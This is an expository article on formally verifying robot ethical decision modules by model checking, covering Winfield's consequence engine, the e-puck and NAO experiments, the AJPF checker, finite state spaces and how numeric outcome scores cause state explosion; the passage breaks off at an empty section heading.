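# Model checking of robot ethical decision modules: finite search spaces and numeric outcome values

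## How a robot's ethical decision module works and what it means to verify it

An ethical decision module is the part of a robot's software that compares the robot's possible actions by ethical rules, then selects one or vetoes some. Model checking is a method for proving that a program meets a stated requirement in every possible run, whereas a demonstration covers only the runs someone watched. Since the early 2010s, a fairly small group of researchers, most of them in Britain, has tried to apply model checking to these modules. They reason that a module on which people's safety depends should come with the kind of evidence engineers demand of other safety-critical software. This is difficult because model checking searches exhaustively, and the obvious way to compare actions is to score them with numbers, which can add a great many cases to the search.

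Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first such module to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, who built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, assembled evidence about the situation in logical form, and blocked the command if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms, and *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the development from Arkin's work to present designs that mix learned risk estimates with symbolic rules. A small wheeled robot from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory came between the two. It is a much simpler machine and a good starting point, because its ethical rule takes only a few lines.

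### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) imagines a robot near a person who is walking towards a dangerously deep hole. The robot has four possible actions. If it stands still or moves ahead and to the left, it stays safe and the person falls in. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it moves ahead and to the right, it will probably bump into the person before she reaches the hole. A robot that considered only its own safety would stand still or go left to avoid the collision, even though the collision is the only tolerable outcome for the person.

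To find that choice, the robot predicts the results of its possible actions with a component that Winfield and his co-authors call the consequence engine. The engine takes the current positions of the robot and the person from a tracking system. It then works through the list of possible actions, simulating the robot carrying out each one while the person keeps walking, and records what happens to both. An evaluator gives each result an outcome value, a number for how dangerous it is. The suggested scale runs from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision. The engine passes its results on only after it has simulated the last action.

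| Robot's action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls into the hole |

The selection rule has two branches. If the person is equally safe whichever action the robot takes, the rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the action or actions with the least unsafe outcome for the person. In the table the person's scores differ (10, 10, 4, 10), so the second branch applies and the rule returns "ahead right". If she were walking well clear of both the hole and the robot, all her scores would be 0 and the first branch would apply. The first branch also applies if she scores 10 under every action, because the rule treats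 equal scores as equally safe, so the robot does not enter the hole when doing so would not help her.

The resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics is deliberate. Under that law, a robot may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues add that an ethicist need not accept the result as ethics in any formal sense. Winfield (2014) stresses that the engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller and only inhibits actions, which makes it a governor.

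The team then built it. They used e-pucks, small mobile robots of a simple kind, and let one of them, robot A, be the ethical robot. A second e-puck, H, played the person. H drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles at close range, but it had no means of sensing the hole, which was a virtual square of 60 by 60 cm in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The engine itself ran on a laptop over WiFi, because the simulator was too heavy for the robot's own processor. It started afresh every half-second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second bought some 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to follow about thirty possible moves for ten seconds each. (With thirty moves to rank, the team replaced the 0, 4 and 10 of the table with a weighted sum of several quantities.)

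When A was alone in the arena, it drove round the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A left its path each time and drove at H, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned it away. A then returned to its route. The third trial added another stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account for general readers, reports that A saved one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

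In those 14 failures, A had time to save one of the two robots but lost both. The videos show it starting towards one and then switching to the other, which Winfield calls dithering. The team had left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they considered that a matter for ethics, not engineering. When A did succeed, small irregularities in the starting positions and times had broken the tie. Nobody had programmed A to dither, but the engine keeps no memory from one half-second to the next, so a series of individually defensible choices can add up to a useless path. A had succeeded in every run of the first two trials, and the team found the problem only because, by Winfield's account, they wanted something more for their paper than "we built it and it works just fine".

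### Where the module sits

Most robot control software has layers, and *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual three. The top layer sets goals, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks a goal into tasks, such as going to the fridge and opening the door. The lowest layer turns a task into movements of wheels, legs or arms. The paper adds an ethical layer between the middle and lowest layers. It receives the tasks that the robot might carry out next and passes on the most ethically appropriate one for execution. This placement is sensible because a motor command such as "raise arm" can't be judged ethically without knowing its purpose, whereas a task such as "walk to the point where the person's path crosses this line" has consequences that a simulator can predict.

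The team built this later design on humanoid NAO robots and divided the original engine's work among separate parts. One part simulates each task and measures the result, for instance how near the person comes to danger. Another, the ethical decision module proper, compares the results by the ethical rules and selects a task. A recorder logs everything, like an aircraft's black box. The ethical layer also has its own planner, because a module that only vetoes tasks can never rescue anybody if the controller above it would not propose stepping into a stranger's path. The e-puck team had avoided this problem by having the controller offer a whole grid of positions as possible moves. Bremner and colleagues object that this is feasible only in a small arena, and that rewriting the controller to serve the ethics gives up the independence that made a separate layer attractive. In their robot, when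 every task on offer leaves the person too close to danger, the planner generates up to three interception points.

Keeping the decision module independent of the robot's other software leaves less to verify. Navigation software estimates positions from noisy sensors and plans paths by approximate methods, and nobody has a practical way of proving the whole of it correct. A module that picks one task from a short list is small enough to check. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies a similar separation to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear stores. A standard navigation package, which is left unverified, drives the robot, while a separate safety module applies a single rule, which is to stop if an obstacle is too close. A small intermediary program passes the navigation commands to the wheels unless the safety module has signalled a stop, in which case it sends zero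 velocity. The safety module does not rank options ethically, but it is separated from the navigation software in the same way as an ethical decision module.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013), which predates the e-puck experiments, gives a deeper reason. A robot's choices are finite, but their effects in the physical world are typically infinite in variety. The paper therefore proposes verifying the choices, given whatever information the module has, and leaving the physics to other methods. The claim to be proved becomes "the module never deliberately chooses what its own information marks as bad", which is weaker than "nothing bad ever happens". The paper acknowledges that this guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their external effects. The public may care mainly about those effects, but a proof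 about them would rest on a model of the world full of hidden assumptions, and it may be worth less than a more modest proof about the actual program.

### Testing and proof

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use the standard definition of verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. The familiar method is testing, which means running the system in chosen situations and observing what it does. Testing is valuable because it involves the real machine, with its slipping wheels and late messages. But as the dithering robot showed, a test is evidence only about the situations it covers, and somebody has to think of those first.

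Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof. It needs a formal description of the system and a specification, which is the requirement written as a logical formula precise enough that any given run of the system either satisfies it or does not. One can then try to deduce the formula from the description, as a mathematician would prove a theorem. Benjumea and colleagues did this for the intermediary program in their inspection robot, using a tool that automatically proved that a stop request always yields zero velocity.

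Model checking is the other main route. A model checker is a program that takes a model defining all of a system's possible runs and checks the formula against every run by searching the states the system can reach. Logicians write M ⊨ φ when the model M satisfies the formula φ. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds in every run of the model. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the failing run as a counterexample, which the engineer can follow step by step to see what went wrong.

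A counterexample does not always mean the program is wrong. Bremner and colleagues used a model checker to try to prove that the ethical decision module, given three candidate tasks, would eventually select one. The checker quickly returned a counterexample. The module selects nothing if no task ranks best, and the artificial inputs used in the check included inconsistent rankings, in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Distances in a real room do not produce such rankings. The model of the environment was too permissive, and the team had to add assumptions about it before the proof succeeded. The check still showed that the program relies on consistent rankings and selects nothing without them.

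Requirements on robots usually involve time, and ordinary logic has no operators for it. Model checkers therefore use temporal logic, which adds operators to describe a whole run. Two of these operators matter most here.

"Always", written □, means that something holds at every moment of the run from now on. The symbol ¬ means "not", so for the e-puck, □ ¬(A is in the hole) means that A is never in the hole. The property is false if A is in the hole at even one moment of one run.

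"Eventually", written ◇, means that something holds now or at some later moment. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) give the example that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A counterexample must be a complete run that ends or loops forever without the robot forming this belief, because no single moment can refute the property.

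The nuclear inspection robot was required to stop immediately on detecting an obstacle within 5 cm. Benjumea and colleagues verified the property □(too close → ◇ stopped), which combines the "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) operators. It means that whenever the safety module believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. Their model checker cannot express deadlines, so the formula omits "immediately", and a robot that stopped days later would satisfy it. They acknowledge this, and partly to cover such gaps, they also tested the robot in a laboratory by moving obstacles into its way while it drove. It stopped every time, though neither the tests nor the verification could have replaced the other.

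### BDI agents and what AJPF runs

The word "believes" in these properties is a technical term from belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming, in which a program, called an agent, decides by applying explicit rules to its beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms don't imply that the agent has an inner life. A belief is a statement stored in a table about the robot or its surroundings, such as "the human is close to danger", and it may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing.

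A rule has a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a body, which lists the actions to perform and the beliefs to add or delete if the condition holds. The agent repeats a reasoning cycle in which it collects new information and stores it as beliefs, looks for a rule whose guard is true, and executes that rule's body. The inspection robot's agent has only one rule. When the belief "too close" appears, the agent performs the action "stop moving" and adds the belief "stopped". Separate code reads the laser scanner and produces the belief "too close" whenever the smallest distance falls below 5 cm, so the agent never handles the distance itself.

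In Bremner and colleagues' agent, one rule calls the planner if every proposed task would bring the person too close to danger. Other rules pick the best task from the list and add the belief that it is now the current task. The movement layer reads this belief and carries out the task. An engineer can find out why the robot walked where it did by looking up which rule fired and which beliefs made its guard true. Because the beliefs and rules are explicit in the program, a model checker can inspect them too, and a property can refer to them directly.

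Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for programs of this kind. It extends Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs. A Java program normally runs on a virtual machine, which is software that executes its instructions. Java PathFinder uses a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take a different branch, so it executes all the paths through the program. AJPF adds support for BDI agents. The agent program runs in an interpreter written in Java, the interpreter runs on the modified virtual machine, and the checker can access the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as they change. AJPF's property language has the temporal operators and a belief operator B, where B(r, p) means that agent r believes p.

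A real robot gets its information from sensors, but an agent under AJPF gets it from a verification environment, which stands in for the outside world and feeds the module every combination of inputs. For example, the checker runs the program once with the belief that the person is close to danger and once without it, and does the same for every other input. Dennis and colleagues (2013) see this as an advantage because the proof assumes nothing about how the world behaves. It therefore shows what the agent does whatever information arrives, including combinations that no test designer would have thought of.

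Luckcuck and colleagues count it as a benefit of AJPF that it checks the program the agent will run in operation. Much of model checking instead uses a simplified description written by hand, which may contain mistakes. The benefit applies to the inspection robot, whose rule is written in Gwendolen, a BDI language for which AJPF has an interpreter. This is less true of the NAO robots. Roboticists mostly write in Python, so Bremner and colleagues wrote their agent in it, with their own library for the BDI constructs. A translator then turned the agent into Java data structures, which AJPF ran. The translation is automatic, which avoids hand-copying errors, but the proof applies to the translated agent. For full assurance, they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

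The 2014 e-puck program was written in Python and had no BDI structure, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had to rebuild its consequence engine for AJPF before they could prove anything about it. Dennis and colleagues (2013) also warn that executing real code along every path is typically much slower than checking an abstract model. This warning applies even to a program whose inputs are all yes-or-no beliefs.

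## Why exhaustive search needs a finite state space

A model checker can take a very long time to check a program with only yes-or-no inputs, and on some programs it never finishes. The search is simple enough to carry out by hand, which is the easiest way to see why.

### States, transitions and runs

A state is a record of everything that can affect what a system does next. For a program, this means the value of every variable and the program's current position in its instructions. A transition is a step from one state to another. A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in the system's initial state and follows a transition from each state to the next, either forever or until no transition is possible. A state is reachable if some run contains it. The state space consists of the reachable states and the transitions between them.

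A state can have several outgoing transitions, and the checker has to follow all of them. In a decision module, this branching mostly happens when information arrives, because the program does not determine what the sensors or the simulator will report.

Java PathFinder and AJPF are explicit-state model checkers, so they store states one at a time. Other tools represent whole sets of states, even infinite ones, as logical formulas. The first assumption that Holzmann (2018) lists for the explicit-state method in *Explicit-State Model Checking* is that a state must be a finite list of values, each from a finite range.

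### A search by hand

Suppose a module chooses between two actions, "stay" and "go". For each action it receives two yes-or-no predictions, one for harm to the person and one for harm to the robot. The four predictions make 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. If only one action is predicted to spare the person, the module selects it. If the predictions for the person are the same for both actions, it selects the action predicted to spare the robot, and if the predictions for the robot are also the same, it stays. It then clears its memory and returns to the start. The property to prove is that the module never selects an action predicted to harm the person when the other action is predicted not to.

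The checker keeps a set of visited states and a stack, which holds the path from the initial state to the current one.

1. Put the initial state in the visited set and on the stack.
2. Check the state on top of the stack. If it violates the property, stop and report the contents of the stack.
3. Generate the next untried successor of that state. If it is new, add it to the set and the stack and go back to step 2. If the set already contains it, discard it and try the next one.
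4. When no successors remain, take the state off the stack and continue from the one beneath. This is backtracking. Stop when the stack is empty.

| States stored | Current state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | the first input arrives: no harm to anyone |
| 2 | input 1 | the module selects "stay" |
| 3 | input 1, "stay" selected | property holds; the next state is the start, already stored, so backtrack |
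| 4 | input 2: going harms the robot | the module selects "stay" |
| 5 | input 2, "stay" selected | property holds; backtrack |
| … | … | … |
| 33 | input 16 (harm to both either way), "stay" selected | property holds; no inputs remain, so the search ends |

The module has 33 states: the start, 16 states in which an input has arrived, and 16 in which the module has selected an action. The checker has examined all of them and proved the property.

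If the programmer writes the two tests in the wrong order, the robot's safety comes first. The search runs as before until the seventh input, where staying harms only the robot and going harms only the person. The module selects "go". The stack then holds the three states that form the counterexample: the start, the seventh input and the bad selection. Only one other input, the mirror image of this one, reveals the mistake. A tester who tried eight of the sixteen inputs at random would miss both about 23% of the time.

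Bremner and colleagues describe their own check of the NAO robots' decision module, which follows the same pattern, as a kind of exhaustive testing.

The search above is depth-first, so it follows one run as far as it goes before trying another. A breadth-first search examines all states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. According to Holzmann, both take time proportional to the number of reachable states. Breadth-first search finds the shortest counterexamples, but it needs to store more than depth-first search does to produce one.

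### Where the search stops

The toy search ended because every run led back to a state in the visited set. In general, each step of the search either adds a state to the set or discards a repeat, so if there are finitely many states, the checker must eventually run out of new ones.

Suppose the programmer adds a variable that counts the decisions made so far. After one decision the module returns to the start with the count at 1 instead of 0, which makes it a different state. No state ever repeats. A depth-first search would now keep supplying the first input forever as the count rose, and would never get to the seventh input, even in the program with the mistake. A breadth-first search tries all sixteen inputs before it goes deeper, so it would find the mistake almost at once. But if the program is correct, the breadth-first search doesn't end either. At any point, it has shown only that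 the decisions up to the depth it has searched are sound.

Exhaustive search cannot prove the property because the state space is infinite. The property is still true, as anyone reading the program can see, because the count does not affect the selection.

Real programs can have infinite state spaces for less obvious reasons. *Model Checking Programs* by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, which describes Java PathFinder, gives the example of a Java program that prints "0" in an endless loop. Each print allocates new memory, so the program's state keeps growing although nothing of interest changes. Java PathFinder therefore discards memory that the program can no longer reach, so it prints "0" twice, recognises a state it has already visited and stops. The same paper mentions VeriSoft, a checker for C and C++ programs that stores no states and instead limits the depth of the search. The search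 always ends, but it covers only the part of each run within the limit.

Properties with "eventually" depend on finiteness in another way, because only a complete run can refute them. If such a run is infinite and the state space is finite, the run must revisit some state, so the checker can look for a loop. Holzmann gives an algorithm that does this with a second search nested in the first, which at most doubles the search time. In an infinite state space, a run can go on forever without revisiting a state, so there may be no loop for the checker to find.

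### Why no cleverer search settles every infinite case

Many programs with infinite state spaces can be checked by methods other than visiting each state. But the question of whether a program can reach a given state is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

The usual proof uses a very small machine called a two-counter machine. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, each of which holds a whole number with no upper limit. One of its two kinds of instruction adds 1 to a counter and moves to the next instruction. The other tests a counter. If the counter holds zero, the machine moves to the next instruction; otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the counter and jumps to a stated instruction. In *Certified Decision Procedures for Two-Counter Machines*, Dudenhefner credits Marvin Minsky with pioneering these machines in the 1960s and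 calls them a universal model of computation. This means that, with suitable coding, they can compute anything a computer can, though extremely slowly.

This is possible because a number without an upper limit can encode an entire memory. A string of 0s and 1s can represent the memory, and that string is also a binary number. Adding a 0 to the end doubles the number. The machine can do this to the number in counter A by repeatedly subtracting 1 from A and adding 1 to B twice, until A reaches 0 and B holds the result. Halving removes the last digit. A program needs several such numbers, but they can share one counter as the exponents in 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ, which leaves the other counter free for calculations.

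Suppose a checker could always tell whether a machine ever reaches its last instruction. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own description, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. Either prediction is wrong, and since a two-counter machine can imitate the program, the checker is wrong about a two-counter machine too. Dudenhefner's *Undecidability.CounterMachines.CM2 undec* gives a version of the theorem that the proof checker Coq can verify.

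The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be easy to verify, as the module with the decision count is. The question also becomes decidable if programs have only one counter or cannot test for zero.

### Infinite spaces that collapse

Some infinite state spaces can be treated as finite because their states fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike. Grouping also shrinks finite spaces, as Holzmann shows with noughts and crosses, where the checker Spin explores 5,528 states. Rotating or mirroring a board does not affect the game, so Spin needs to keep only one board from each group of equivalent ones, which leaves 765 states. Grouping is safe if two conditions hold. First, if one state in a group has a transition to some state, every other state in the group must have a transition to a state equivalent to that one. Second,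 the facts used in the property being checked must be the same throughout the group.

Time is the classic example of something that makes a state space infinite. The nuclear inspection robot had to stop "immediately", which its model checker could not express. To state a deadline, a model needs clocks, and a clock can show any real number. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) showed how to search such models exhaustively. A timed automaton has finitely many locations, such as "driving" and "stopped", and a set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition may depend on how a clock compares with a constant (x < 2, for instance) and may reset clocks to zero.

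Imagine that clock x measures the time since an obstacle appeared, with a deadline at 2 seconds, and clock y the time since the module's last decision, with a new one due at 1 second. There are uncountably many pairs of readings. Alur and Dill treat two pairs as equivalent under these conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both pairs, or is past the largest constant that the model compares it with in both.
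- The fractional parts of the clocks come in the same order.
- The same clocks stand exactly at a whole number.

The last two conditions don't apply to a clock past its largest constant. The whole-number parts determine which requirements a clock meets now, and the order of the fractions determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.7, the decision falls due before x reaches 1. The same is true if x is 0.1 and y is 0.2, so the two pairs are grouped together. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.3, the order is reversed, so that pair is in a different group. Once x has passed 2, the deadline has gone, and it makes no difference whether x is 3 or 3,000.

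Alur and Dill call each group a region, and this example has 28. On a plot of y against x, six are single points, 14 are line segments and eight are open areas. Each state of the new, finite model consists of a location and a region, and an ordinary search can go through every state. Constants can be fractions of a second, since multiplying them all by a common denominator makes them whole numbers. The search must ignore loops that fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, because no real robot could follow them.

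Clocks collapse in this way because once a clock has passed the largest constant it is compared with, its exact value has no effect until the next reset. Counters don't, because a counter at a million can still return to zero one step at a time, so its exact value always matters. If the modeller may pause a clock and resume it from the same value, reachability becomes undecidable again.

The number of regions is finite but can still be large. *Models and Analysis for Distributed Systems* gives an upper bound of n!·2ⁿ·(2M+2)ⁿ for n clocks and a largest constant M. For two clocks and a largest constant of 2, the bound is 288, while the actual number is 28. For five clocks and a largest constant of 10, the bound is nearly 20 billion.

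### State explosion

Any real computer has finite memory, so any program running on it has a finite state space, but that space can still be too large to search exhaustively. Holzmann considers two processes that each do nothing except increment a 32-bit counter. Together they have 2⁶⁴ states, or more than 10¹⁹. At 10,000 states a second, a checker would need about 58 million years to visit them all.

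The number is so large because every additional yes-or-no variable can double the state space, an effect specialists call state explosion. With two yes-or-no outcomes per action, the toy module has 16 possible inputs for two actions, 256 for four and about a million for ten. For thirty actions, roughly the number of moves the e-puck robot simulated every half-second, it has about 10¹⁸. Adding agents also multiplies the states. Two copies of the 33-state module running side by side can be in 33² = 1,089 combined states, and five copies in about 39 million.

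Several techniques reduce the number of states the checker has to search. When two parts of a program work on separate data, the order of their steps makes no difference, so the checker can follow one order and skip the others. For a small Java program with two independent threads (parts that run at the same time), Visser and colleagues report that this cut the search from 258 states to 68. Merging states that differed only in where objects were stored in memory brought it down to 38.

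When the states still don't fit in memory, a checker can store less about each one. Holzmann's example has a million states of 1,024 bytes each and a computer with 128 megabytes of free memory, enough for about a tenth of them. The checker can instead compute a short code number from each state and set a single bit at that position in memory, which leaves room for about a billion entries. Occasionally two different states get the same code, and the checker skips the second as if it had seen it before. Any violation it finds is genuine, but a search that finds none has only probably covered every state, so it doesn't prove that there are no violations.

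### What it costs to check the program itself

The memory and time a checker needs depend on the size of each state as well as the number of states. Spin, which Holzmann developed, normally checks a hand-written model, from which the engineer can leave out whatever seems irrelevant, but Java PathFinder has to check the program as it is. A state of a Java program includes every method call in progress in every thread, every object, and a record of which thread has locked what. Visser and colleagues found that in the earliest versions of Java PathFinder, about 50,000 states filled 512 megabytes, or some 10 kilobytes per state, and the checker processed only about 20 states a second.

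They then had the checker store each component of a state once in a table and refer to it by number. Most steps change only one component, so successive states are nearly identical. This and related improvements raised the speed to between 6,000 and 10,000 states a second on the same type of computer. Spin was still at least ten times faster, and they doubted that model checking alone would scale to programs much longer than 10,000 lines.

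They thought this drawback was acceptable because many mistakes exist only in the code. Their example is the Remote Agent, software that controlled a NASA spacecraft. Analysts using Spin had found places where the programmers had forgotten to stop two processes from interfering with each other. Someone later made one of these mistakes again in a neighbouring module, and it deadlocked the software 60,000 miles from Earth, leaving processes stuck waiting for each other. A design document would probably not have included such detail.

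AJPF adds another layer because Java PathFinder has to run the interpreter that runs the agent. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster measured the effect on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies, with messages arriving in every possible combination. AJPF took 11 minutes and 20 seconds to verify the simplest property. When they used AJPF only to generate the state space and Spin to check the property, generation took 11 minutes and 17 seconds and Spin took 4 seconds. Almost all of the time went into running the program along its different paths.

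Using Spin therefore helps only when engineers generate the state space once and use it for several properties. Verifying the five simplest properties separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes in total. Generating the state space for the sixth and most complicated property took 22 minutes, and Spin then needed less than half a minute to check each of the six. AJPF alone could not check the sixth because it ran out of stack memory while preparing the property.

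The size of the search depends heavily on what the program branches on. Dennis and colleagues modelled an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a collision course 90% of the time. An ordinary simulation would draw a random decimal number between 0 and 1 and compare it with 0.9. Under Java PathFinder, drawing that number could open 2⁶⁴ branches, although the program uses it only to decide whether the radar detects the collision course. Dennis and colleagues replaced the random number with a choice from a short list of options, each labelled with its probability, which left the search only two branches to follow.

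## How numeric outcome values enlarge the state space

The radar program drew a single decimal number, but an ethical decision module that compares three actions by five measurements each receives fifteen. Bremner and colleagues wrote that they abandoned the numeric scores of an earlier robot from the same laboratory partly because model checking needs a finite search space, and numbers that can take any value tend to make that space infinite or at least enormous. They granted that a single score for each action is quick to compute and easy to tune, but considered it hard for people to interpret and hard to verify.

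AJPF needs a finite search space, though not every model checker does. Whether numeric outcome values enlarge the state space depends on how the program uses them.

### Two ways to score an action

The e-puck that steered a stand-in for a person away from a hole scored its moves with potential functions. A potential function gives every position a number, so that the robot can find its goal by moving toward higher numbers and avoid hazards by staying away from low ones. According to Dennis and colleagues, the score was a weighted sum of four quantities: how close the move took the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it put one of the "humans" in danger, and how close it brought the robot to the "humans". The robot made the move with the highest score.

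Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used a more elaborate formula. They worked with two NAO robots, one ethical and one playing the human, and two small tables as destinations, one of which counted as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot considered walking to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. For each option it simulated where both of them would end up. It then converted each one's final distance d from the dangerous table, in metres, into a safety level:

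I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The safety level is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm, 0.92 at 50 cm and practically 1 beyond a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

The score, called desirability (D), combines the human's safety level Iₕ, the robot's safety level Iᵣ and a number O for obedience. O is 1 if the action carries out an order from the human, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if the human has given no order.

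- If Iₕ is above 0.75, D = Iᵣ + 0.75 × O.
- If Iₕ is 0.75 or below, D = Iₕ.

A safety level of 0.75 corresponds to about 36 cm. Suppose the human is standing well out of the way and orders the robot to go to the dangerous table. Obeying scores 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83. Going to the safe table scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the robot obeys. Without the order, the scores are 0.08 and 1, and the robot chooses the safe table. The ethical layer enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that noise in the scores doesn't make the robot switch back and forth.

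### Fifteen numbers

Bremner and colleagues later used the same kind of robot in an arena of the same size, 3 by 2.5 metres. Their simulator outputs five measurements for each task: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how long the robot would wait at the interception point before the human arrived, and how far the robot would have to walk. Three tasks therefore produce 15 values.

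A computer normally stores a decimal number in 64 bits, which can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, so 15 such numbers have at most 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁸⁹. Real numbers in the mathematical sense would have infinitely many combinations, while any program on a real machine has a finite number, but one still too large to search. Rounding the measurements reduces the number of combinations. The table below counts one state per combination and assumes 10,000 states a second, the highest speed that Java PathFinder's developers reported for their improved version.

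| Values allowed per measurement | Combinations of 15 measurements | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ (full precision) | about 10²⁸⁹ | about 10²⁷⁷ years |
| 300 (1 cm steps over 3 m) | about 10³⁷ | more than 10²⁵ years |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | about 3,200 years |
| 3 | about 14 million | 24 minutes |

Only the last row is practical, and three values per measurement amount to little more than "near", "middling" and "far".

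Most of the 10³⁷ combinations in the second row could never occur, because all 15 measurements follow from a few facts about the room. Recording each robot's position to the nearest centimetre gives 75,000 positions per robot and about 5.6 billion pairs. The human may be heading for either table, which makes about 11 billion situations if walking speeds are fixed. At 10,000 situations a second, the checker would need 13 days, or longer if it had to run the simulator each time.

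Much of the explosion therefore comes from the verification environment, which supplies every combination of inputs, including those that could not occur in a room. To reduce the count to 11 billion, an engineer would have to include the room's geometry in the check, and the proof would then hold only if that geometry was right. Dennis and colleagues did this when they rebuilt the e-puck experiment for AJPF. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid because they needed a finite state space. A robot and two humans can occupy such a grid in at most 25³ = 15,625 ways.

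### Constants, inputs and running totals

A number adds states only if its value can differ from one state to another. A constant in the rules has the same value in every state, so it adds none.

The rebuilt consequence engine, for example, uses the scores that Winfield and colleagues had suggested: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. For each action, the engine adds up the scores of everything predicted to happen to the human, and does the same for the robot. With two possible mishaps, a collision and a fall, each total can only be 0, 4, 10 or 14. AJPF verified the engine with these numbers in place. If the programmers had scored a collision at 4.37 instead of 4, there would still be four possible totals and the search would take no longer. The same is true of the constants 10, 0.25 and 0.75 in the desirability formula. However, a proof covers only the constants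 in the program at the time, so an engineer who changes one has to run the check again. To cover every possible value of a constant, the checker would have to vary it like any other input.

Numeric inputs enlarge the state space because the checker has to combine each value of one input with each value of every other input. A distance reported by the simulator, for example, can be different each time the module runs, so the checker has to cover all its possible values. Computing a score from these inputs adds a few intermediate steps but no new branches, because the same inputs always give the same score.

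Running totals are a bigger problem than inputs because they may have no upper limit. Suppose a module added up every harm score since the robot was switched on, perhaps to make it more cautious after a run of high scores. The constants 4 and 10, which caused no difficulty on their own, would produce totals of 4, 8, 10, 12, 14 and eventually every larger even number. As with a program that counts its decisions, the search might never return to an earlier state. On a real machine the total would eventually overflow or stop growing, but only after far more steps than any checker could explore.

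Capping the total limits the number of states, if the rules allow it. If they test only whether the harm has reached 100, the program can record any higher total as 100, which leaves 49 possible values. None of the consequence engines described here needs a cap, because they start each round of decisions without the scores from the previous one.

Looking back, Bremner and colleagues mention another obstacle to verifying the e-puck besides numbers. Its ethical code was written in Python and tightly embedded in a larger program, which made it difficult to extract an accurate model. That difficulty would have remained even if every input had been a yes-or-no belief.

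### How Java PathFinder treats decimals

Java PathFinder executes the program, so it can do the arithmetic itself. Given a distance of 0.36 metres, it computes the safety level as any Java virtual machine would and continues executing with the result.

With numeric outcome values, the checker is less reliable at recognising states it has already visited, because it compares stored values bit by bit and floating-point arithmetic rounds. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3. Two runs that add the same quantities in a different order can end with scores that differ only in the last digit, and the checker will treat the results as two separate states.

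The larger problem is choosing inputs. When a program calls for an arbitrary yes-or-no value, or a whole number from a small range, Java PathFinder tries every possibility. It can't do this for decimals because there are far too many. The programmer has to specify a short list of values to try, commonly one just below a threshold, the threshold itself, and one just above it. If the program draws a random number in the ordinary way, the checker by default continues with that one number instead of branching to try others.

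A short list of test values makes the search finite, but the result is a proof only if those values cover every case the rules distinguish. Bremner and colleagues set a danger threshold of 1.5 metres for the human. If two tasks both leave her closer to danger than that, their module selects the one that leaves her further away. With test values of 1.49, 1.50 and 1.51 metres, only one value is below the threshold, so any two tasks that both endanger the human will be tied. The checker would never examine a choice between a bad outcome and a worse one, so it would report no error even if a programmer had written that comparison backwards.

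Adding 0.5 and 1 metre to the list would expose this mistake. With three distances inside the threshold, three tasks can fall in any order, so the list covers every case this rule can distinguish. But someone has to work that out by studying the rule, because Java PathFinder only tries the values it is given and cannot check whether they are enough.

### What a single score conceals

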